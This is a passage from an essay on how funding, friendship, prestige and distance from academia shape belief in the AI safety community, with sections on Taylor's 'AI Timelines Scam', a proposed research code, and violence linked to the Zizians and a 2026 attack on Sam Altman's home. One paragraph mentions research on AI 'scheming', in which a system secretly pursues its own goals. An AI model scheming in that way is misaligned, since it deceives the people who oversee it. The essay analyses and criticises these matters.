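| Forecasting | A way to show good judgement in numbers | Forecasters see one another's estimates and may drift towards them |
| Research papers | A record to show employers | Readers may share the author's assumptions |
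| Prize competitions | Money and attention without a degree or contacts | Sponsors choose the question and the judges |

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers from the same forums on how to make the models safer. The researchers say many real careers look like this. At each stage she takes advice mainly from people who took the same path, though nobody deceives her.

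Medicine also recruits students, awards prizes and teaches newcomers what to count as evidence, so describing these practices in the AI safety community can't show that its conclusions are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, who study present harms like discrimination. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than those groups.

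In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship among AI safety and ethics researchers across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Safety researchers did 73.5 per cent of their collaborating within their own field, and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. About 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. But half the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the divide is less complete than those percentages suggest. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, and so missed much of the work that people do outside universities.

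### How a belief can pay without anyone lying

Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI catastrophe and 100 find it convincing. If most of those 100 go to work in AI safety and almost none of the others do, a survey of the field ten years later will find that nearly everyone agrees. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks to an outsider, because nine in ten of the people who heard the case were not persuaded. Geology also attracts people with a shared interest, but they can enter the field without already agreeing about how old a particular rock is.

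Recruiters can strengthen the effect by looking for people like themselves, who are likely to agree with them. *Now what*, a LessWrong essay about bringing people into the field, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a person multiplies his impact by finding two others like himself. The essay objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

Friendship can also tie members to a community. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, encourages its organisers to hold social events and help members make friends, as a choir or a church might. A member who later changes his mind about AI therefore risks losing his friends as well as his cause.

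Much of the field's money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder connected with effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. The article describes a small world in which researchers, grant-makers and company employees share offices and flats and have romantic relationships with one another. For example, the founder of one evaluation group's parent organisation now leads safety work at the American government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

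A researcher in this community who stops believing in the danger may have to find another job, and perhaps another home. Even if she never misreports her views, that pressure may make her slower to look for flaws in an argument that supports her job. After three people from one organisation launched a start-up, casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum that money can keep people from noticing the alternatives, and that they will sincerely believe they decided for other reasons. He added that he couldn't know whether this had happened.

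Prestige is a subtler reward. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that AI safety communities admire original research by lone geniuses more than building organisations. If so, they may also give little credit for the dull work of checking someone else's result. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, suggests that people keep debating when advanced AI will arrive because it feels like a game and they want to be right. On her account, people earn esteem for forecasts that may not affect what they do.

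Some incentives discourage alarm. AI companies pay far more than charities or universities, so a safety researcher who became less worried about the risk could often earn more by joining one. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Money may therefore push opinion in opposite directions in different parts of the field.

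### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, made the best-known version of this criticism from inside the community. Her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argues that social and financial pressures make people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) too soon. She begins with an unnamed organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might speed up AGI's arrival. A colleague of hers admired this as a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

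Taylor then describes several pressures. Promising quick results brings in money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union but did not succeed. Fear of rivals also brings in money. When Japan announced an ambitious AI programme in 1982, American companies and the Defense Department responded with programmes of their own, and Japan's then fell far short of its goals. Critics can be shunned. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the AI research of the 1960s, colleagues at MIT who worked on AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him.

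Although Taylor used the word "scam" in her title, she wrote that most of the people involved were deceiving themselves, not consciously lying. Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected that the word turned an ordinary bias into an accusation of fraud. He also thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about pressures in the other direction. Another reader noted that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding feared another, so they had reason to keep their predictions modest.

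Her complaint about secrecy was harder to answer. Defenders compared AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that a physicist in the 1930s might have had good reasons to keep quiet about whether a bomb was possible. Someone in the discussion suggested that forecasters compromise by publishing their estimate and saying how much of it rests on reasons they won't share. Outsiders still couldn't check those reasons, but they would know how much the estimate depended on them.

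Taylor did not rule out early AGI, but she saw no merit in the technical arguments for it, and AI's progress since 2019 counts against her view. One reader who had shared her doubts returned to the discussion six years later and admitted badly underestimating AI's practical effects. The people with an interest in promoting AI had been right about the direction of its progress, though Taylor's account of the incentives could still be right.

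### What the field lost by leaving universities

Transformer blames some of these problems on the field's distance from academia. Much AI-safety research appears on LessWrong or as preprints, before anyone outside the author's circle has reviewed it. Researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. One independent researcher who was building a team said it was much easier to hire someone he knew than to vet a stranger.

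The drawback is that specialists elsewhere don't get the chance to object. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Transformer also describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares research on scheming with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' signs. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

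Defenders can reply that universities gave the field little choice. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A student who wanted to work on alignment in 2010 would have struggled to find a supervisor, and even more to find three expert reviewers. University review is also slow, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a long time in AI.

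Universities' hostility explains why the community built its own institutions, but it is a weaker excuse for relying on them today. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one leading training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons non-academic researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual venues, and none of them was about hostile universities. The researchers said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

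### Norms against motivated reasoning

The rationalists know about these dangers and have developed customs to counter them. One is to discuss whether a claim is true before discussing why someone made it. This guards against the genetic fallacy and lets people change their minds without admitting to bad character, but it can also protect someone whose motives deserve attention. The effective altruism movement received large sums from Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Time reported in 2023 that the movement's leaders had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. Taylor defended discussing motives, arguing that nobody can assess technical arguments in isolation because social pressures also determine which arguments people get to read.

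Writers on LessWrong often state their confidence at the top of a post so that readers don't mistake a guess for a finding. Taylor labelled her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" as opinion and said that she had suggestive evidence, not proof, but far more people will have remembered the title than the label. Numbers can also mislead, because a date produced by a forecaster's model may look better founded than the guesses that went into it. Stating a probability improves judgement only if someone later checks it.

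Betting penalises careless estimates, but it works poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by a certain date, and a sceptic offers to pay her $3,000 if it arrives in exchange for $1,000 if it doesn't. On her own estimate she would break even on average, so turning down the bet wouldn't show that she was insincere. If the bet is on extinction, there is also nobody left to collect. Yudkowsky and Caplan avoided this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 at once, with Yudkowsky agreeing to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This is effectively a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, so it reveals little about how likely Yudkowsky thinks the end is.

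Disclosing interests, as Transformer does in a note about its funder, lets readers adjust for them. But a standard disclosure covers grants and shares, and rarely friendships, former flatmates or the wish to be invited back. Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than advisers who didn't have to, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

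The community also pays people to criticise it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk. The fund ended two months later when FTX collapsed. Sponsors award such prizes for disagreement they can follow and find interesting, so a critic who rejects their whole way of thinking is less likely to win. People who think the subject is a waste of time are also unlikely to enter.

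A rarer practice is to set a date for reconsidering. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that the community rethink its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much the same as when the essay appeared. Its author admits that this condition is hard to define, so people could disagree in 2028 about whether it had been met. AI has advanced so much since the essay was published that the condition already looks unlikely to hold. Still, a vague commitment made in advance is better than none, because critics can quote it.

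### The code proposed in July 2026

These customs depend on individuals choosing to follow them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a written code that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to every research claim. He argues that safety research needs stricter standards than other AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. An error rate of 0.1 per cent is excellent for a program that labels photographs, but in a system that controls something dangerous, those rare errors may matter most.

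The code has eight principles, among them independent verification and a structured account of what researchers don't know. Reviewers would score papers against these principles on a three-level scale, and the code includes seven measures to stop people from gaming the scores. Navaie adds a four-level ladder for disclosure, so that researchers can protect dangerous details or commercial secrets without withholding everything. That might answer Taylor's complaint, if a trusted outsider could examine the secret reasons for a forecast. The code certifies only that others can check the evidence for a claim, not that any AI system is safe.

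In a first test of current practice, Navaie coded ten alignment papers himself. To the field's credit, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. The test is also somewhat unfair to new papers, which nobody has had time to replicate. Navaie did not code ordinary AI papers for comparison. He is preparing a larger study of at least 30 alignment papers with a second coder.

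The main obstacle is getting laboratories to adopt the code. A laboratory that follows it when others don't has to wait for outside checks while its rivals publish. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which funders and conferences could solve by requiring every laboratory to follow the code. But the field's funders and conference organisers often belong to the same circle as the researchers, so the code would also need enforcers from outside that circle.

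### Members who take catastrophe as a licence

Norms of discussion matter most when a conclusion could get someone killed. A person who is sure that AI will soon kill everyone might multiply the probability by the harm and decide that violence against its developers is justified. Yudkowsky argued against this reasoning in his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In his view, people evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power, so anyone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should first suspect their own reasoning. *You can't trust violence* adds the practical objections that terrorism would discredit the movement, give governments a reason to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder.

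The Zizians are the most notorious group to have come out of the rationalist community. The press named them after Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz and attended rationalist events in the San Francisco area. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others, some of them masked, for blocking the entrance to a retreat that a rationalist training organisation was attending. News reports connect six deaths with the group:

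- In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword. He lost an eye and shot one of them dead.
- At the end of that year, someone shot dead the parents of one of LaSota's associates in Pennsylvania.
- On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged an associate of the group.
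- Three days later, a border patrol agent and another associate died in a shoot-out at a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors charged the driver of the car, who survived.

None of the dead worked on AI. Reporters and prosecutors describe disputes over rent, a witness and a traffic stop, so these killings are poor evidence that fear of AI leads to murder. LaSota did take up ideas from the community, including theories of rational decision-making, and combined them with militant veganism and a belief that the two halves of a brain can be different people. The 2019 protest targeted rationalist organisations, which LaSota had come to regard as corrupt. Community members posted a warning about the group on LessWrong in early 2023, after the first attack on Lind and almost two years before his murder.

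The attack on Sam Altman's house is much more closely connected with AI. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told journalists in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and might have been an accomplice.

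Moreno-Gama had spent about two years on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described his involvement. He had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no role and attended no events. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one of his messages: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that favours civil disobedience, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

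### What the movement changed

Most of the known safeguards were in place before the attack. Elmore had expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its offices after callers reported that one founder, Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people there. By then he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute and disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police and AI companies about him. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a PauseAI US statement from that month that its volunteers had to sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Stop AI later said it had removed both founders in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

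After the firebombing, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but colleagues intervened because investigators might need them. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). These changes are modest, because a volunteer agreement binds only volunteers, and moderators can ban a frightening stranger but can't treat or detain him.

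PauseAI's tone towards its opponents may be a more useful restraint. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes many employees of AI companies as people who feel trapped in a race they can't stop. A follower who sees them that way has less reason to hate them than one who sees them as murderers.

### When a community deserves blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. This is plausible and a good reason for speakers to choose their words carefully, but the concern would also apply to many people outside the movement. In 2015, for example, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.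 Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force.

Hostility to AI also has sources that have nothing to do with extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two days after the firebombing, someone fired at Altman's house, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the reaction of ordinary Instagram users, who cheered the attack on, the most frightening. He thinks the wider rise in political violence needs an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

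A single attacker isn't enough to show that a movement makes people violent. If 20,000 people follow a movement online, and one in 20,000 similar people would commit a serious attack in a given year anyway, we should expect about one attacker a year among its followers even if the movement has no effect. Its ideas might still have led the attacker to target an AI executive, which is a smaller influence than making him violent but still puts the executive in danger.

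Stronger evidence would justify blaming the community. Such evidence could show that leaders encouraged violence, praised it afterwards, or protected the group's reputation by keeping quiet about a member they knew was dangerous. It could also show that members commit more violence than people of the same age with similar mental health, and that the rate rises the longer they belong. The public record on PauseAI contains no such evidence, and Stop AI reported its own co-founder. In the Zizians' case, the questions are who in the community knew what after the 2022 sword attack, and whether those people told the police as well as other LessWrong readers.

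### Loyalty among founders and investors

Founders and investors also recruit and reward one another, but they do more of it in private. In 2025 the journalist Ben Smith of Semafor described a network of chat groups, some with disappearing messages, in which Andreessen, Srinivasan and others had discussed politics with writers and activists since about 2020. Private chats let people try out unpopular opinions without the press reporting them. But outsiders can't correct the members' mistakes, and members who disagree can leave. Sacks left one group in April 2025 during an argument over Trump's tariffs and asked for a new one with only smart people.

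Warnings spread quickly in these circles, and sometimes they help cause what they predict. In March 2023, founders and investors urged one another in private messages to take their money out of Silicon Valley Bank. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The bank had made serious losses, so there was reason for alarm, but each withdrawal also gave the remaining customers more reason to leave.

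Among investors, loyalty can replace checking, as friendship can in AI safety. An investor who publicly criticises a famous founder may not hear about his next company. When Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, Andreessen messaged him to offer $250 million "with no additional work required". The public learned of this offer only because Twitter sued Musk, whereas anyone can read Taylor's essay and the replies to it.
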